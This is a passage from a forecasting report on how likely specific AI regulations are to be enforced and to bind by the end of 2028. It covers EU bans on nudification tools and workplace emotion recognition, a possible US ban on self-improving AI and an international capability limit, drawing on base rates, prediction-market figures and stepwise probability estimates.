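Forecasting a ban's first fine is different from forecasting whether the ban will work. The banned conduct clearly declined under four of the 13 bans with a known result, and at least partly declined under ten. From these counts, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of a clear decline and a 73% chance of at least a partial one. None of the four clear successes has a recorded sanction in its first two years, though for three of them the date of the first sanction is unknown.

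### Adjusting for visibility, numbers, reach and value

Theory and the record both suggest that a ban binds more easily when breaches are visible, the regulated parties are few, the enforcer can reach them, and they lose little by complying. Fourteen cases are too few to measure each effect, but they can suggest a direction. Six of the bans applied to fairly small or well-identified groups of companies within the enforcer's reach: roaming operators, subsidised carriers, TikTok's distributors, Meta, and the suppliers of ZTE and Huawei. The banned conduct fell at least partly in five of these six cases, which gives an estimated rate of 75% by Laplace's rule. It also fell at least partly in two of the four bans on robocallers, telemarketers, chip resellers and Clearview, which gives 50% by the same rule.

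Frontier developers look more like the suppliers than the robocallers, because there are only a handful of them and they have offices and assets. But the activity a red line would restrict is worth far more to them than Huawei's orders were to TSMC, and governments regard it as strategically important. The United States suspended or traded away several clear bans when they interfered with its dealings with China. It is also hard to measure whether a model exceeds a capability limit, as the dispute over perplexity showed.

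Staffing is a weaker constraint in the EU than it was. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, equivalent to about 30% of its 2025 workforce. More staff need not mean quick fines, however. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. Developers that refuse to provide information face fines of up to 1% of turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

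Ray Sun, who maintains a worldwide tracker of AI regulation, sees a similar gap elsewhere. In *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*, he concludes that binding rules on frontier models are arriving faster than their enforcement (Sun, 2026). He also records that sanctions may not last. An Italian court annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

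### What prediction platforms expect

Most of the relevant public forecasts are about treaties rather than enforcement. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, has several questions on agreements between the United States and China. One of them, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has much smaller markets, including one within *AI Singularity (props)*.

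| Question | Platform | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | 9% | June 2026 |
| US–China treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030 | Metaculus | 5% | June 2026 |
| Both countries party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI by 2030 | Metaculus | 20% | October 2024 |
| Same question | Metaculus | 19% | July 2025 |
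| Same question | Metaculus | 16% | August 2025 |
| US–China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | Manifold | 6% | March 2026 |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034 | Manifold | 23% | March 2026 |

Much of the variation between forecasts comes from how the questions are worded. A treaty that only required countries to report large training runs might count as monitoring but would not limit anything. The 9% forecast is higher than the 5% one despite its earlier deadline, probably because an "agreement" is easier to reach than a treaty. These two questions had 144 and 110 forecasters, which is a decent number for the platform.

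All these forecasts predate the proposals of autumn 2026, when developers began asking for limits, so they may now be slightly low. However, a Metaculus question on whether three AI labs would constrain capabilities before 2026 resolved "No".

The closest Metaculus question to a national ban is whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. In June 2026, forecasters gave that a 39.9% chance. If the chance is the same every year, that works out to about 2% a year, or roughly 5% by the end of 2028.

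Policy writers are also doubtful about a broad deal. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) argues that a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely, but that the two presidents could cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) presents a draft with legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. The paper argues that the agreement would work technically if governments implemented it today, but concedes that the political will does not exist.

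### Four red lines, step by step

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as in the invented robocall example, gives the chance that a sanction will stop the banned conduct. The percentages below are this reference's own estimates for the end of 2028, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Nudification ban (EU) | Workplace emotion-recognition ban (EU) | Ban on self-improving AI (US) | International capability limit |
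|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 100% | 100% | 3–10% | 2–8% |
| Enforcer empowered | 95–99% | 97–99% | 40–70% | 15–35% |
| Breach detected | 90–97% | 50–75% | 20–45% | 20–40% |
| Sanction applied | 55–80% | 40–65% | 25–50% | 10–30% |
| Conduct stopped | 20–40% | 70–90% | 60–85% | 40–70% |
| All five steps | 9–31% | 14–43% | 0.04–1.3% | Below 0.3% |

For the nudification ban, the low end is 1 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.094, or about 9%. Multiplying all the low figures assumes every step goes badly at once, so the extremes of each range are less likely than the middle.

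The first four steps give a 47% to 77% chance of a sanction under the nudification ban, well above the historical starting range. Breaches are easy to see, and any of the 27 member states or the AI Office could act first. The European Commission says individuals can also enforce the ban directly in court. An authority can issue an order without the operator's cooperation, as the Clearview fines showed. The estimate is no higher because no one has yet been sanctioned under the older AI bans, and regulators may prefer to use privacy or platform law.

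Stopping the conduct will be harder, since users can move to another site. There is some encouraging evidence from Australia, where the online safety regulator reported in June 2026 that another three nudification services had withdrawn from the country as pressure mounted, according to Sun. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines remove every result for a website once authorities have seized its domain. If the EU required that, the chance of a large fall in use would be near or above the top of the range.

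Few outsiders can see a breach of the ban on inferring workers' emotions, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that applying any of these bans requires a case-by-case assessment. The chance of a sanction is therefore only 19% to 48%, even though Denmark is already carrying out inspections. But most employers could easily do without the software, so a sanctioned company would probably stop using it.

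The main obstacle to the American ban is adoption. The president would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. A law passed in 2028 might also come too late to have any effect by the end of that year. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but fines for banned practices became possible only a year later (Simmons & Simmons, *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, 2025). The figure for detection is low partly because there may be no violations to detect.

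An international limit would need all of this in several countries, plus a way for rivals to check each other. Counting chips is the most obvious method, but it has not worked reliably. In late November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's most powerful chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China, were in at least two Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed. The discovery came only after the chips had been installed.

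These estimates leave out companies that comply before anyone punishes them. A second estimate multiplies the chances of the first two steps by the chance that most regulated activity then stops or stays within the limit, with or without a sanction.

| Red line | Chance of broad compliance once an enforcer is in place | Overall chance that it binds by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification ban | 15–35% | 14–35% |
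| Workplace emotion-recognition ban | 55–80% | 53–79% |
| US ban on self-improving AI | 40–70% | 0.5–5% |
| International capability limit | 40–70% | 0.1–2% |

The workplace ban is less likely than the nudification ban to produce a sanction, but more likely to bind. The two capability limits have a fair chance of binding if governments adopt them and give somebody the power to enforce them. Their overall chances are low mainly because governments would have to do both within about two years.

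### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, would probably consider the adoption estimates too pessimistic. In an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, he argues that governments and inventors have often delayed or abandoned technologies that seemed inevitable. Countries gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

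Maas also thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that were never built get less attention than weapons that armies used. When historians find a case of restraint, they may wrongly conclude that the technology would never have worked. If he is right, a table of famous bans has the wrong denominator, because it leaves out cases in which restraint succeeded so early that no ban was necessary.

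The usual reply is that restraint often came from low demand. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and a 10-gigaton bomb had little military use beyond what smaller bombs could already do. Giving up technologies of little value is weak evidence of whether companies would give up AI that could do most paid work. The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, claims that agents able to replace workers "will inevitably be created" because they would be so useful. The Cosmos Institute quotes this claim but rejects its reasoning.

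Low demand can't explain every case, since some governments badly wanted nuclear weapons and still stopped pursuing them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection by a research group that studies the future of AI, includes geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But those benefits would be spread across the world, while the country that went first would take much of the blame. An AI developer can keep a large share of what its model earns, so the temptation is stronger than a comparison of total value would suggest.

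Maas concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long period of development without profitable products. His history is a good reason not to put the chance of adopting an international limit near zero. It has less bearing on the later steps, because in many of his cases governments cancelled their own projects, so there was no private violator to catch. Even if his argument justified doubling the estimated chance of adoption, to between 4% and 16%, the overall chance that the limit would bind by the end of 2028 would be only about 0.2% to 4%.

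### Scoring the forecasts at the end of 2028

The following tests would settle the main forecasts on 31 December 2028:

- **Nudification:** an EU authority or court has fined a named operator, or ordered it to stop, under Article 5(1)(ba). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, identifies this as the provision on intimate images of identifiable people. A sanction counts even if the operator appeals. The conduct has fallen enough if the ten largest sites at that time receive under 3.15 million EU visits a month, half the October 2026 figure.
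- **Workplace emotions:** an authority or court has fined a company or ordered it to stop under the AI Act's own ban. A GDPR warning like Myndoor's does not count. The stepwise estimate asks only whether the sanctioned company stopped, because nobody measures total use. For broad compliance, at least half of a sample of ten suppliers that sell such tools elsewhere must withhold them from EU employers.
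- **Self-improving AI:** a US federal statute forbids developers to build or run AI that improves itself beyond a stated point. A reporting duty or a voluntary accord does not count. The law binds if an outside audit finds that most frontier developers have kept within it.
- **International limit:** the United States and China have both accepted a binding limit with a test that an outsider could apply. A joint statement or a hotline for incidents does not count. The same audit test would show whether the limit binds.

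A Brier score can compare two sets of forecasts, even though no single outcome can prove a probability wrong. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The rough midpoints of the ranges are 62% for a nudification sanction, 34% for a workplace sanction, 6% for an American statute and 5% for an international limit. The table compares these figures with a simpler forecast that uses the historical 17% for each EU ban and the same figures for the other two. The comparison is for the case where neither capability limit is adopted.

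| Sanctions by the end of 2028 | Score of adjusted forecasts | Score using 17% for both EU bans |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification only | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Both EU bans | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Workplace only | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The adjusted forecasts will be more accurate than the historical rate only if somebody is sanctioned under the nudification ban. If nobody is, visible breaches and political support raise the chance of enforcement less than these estimates assume.
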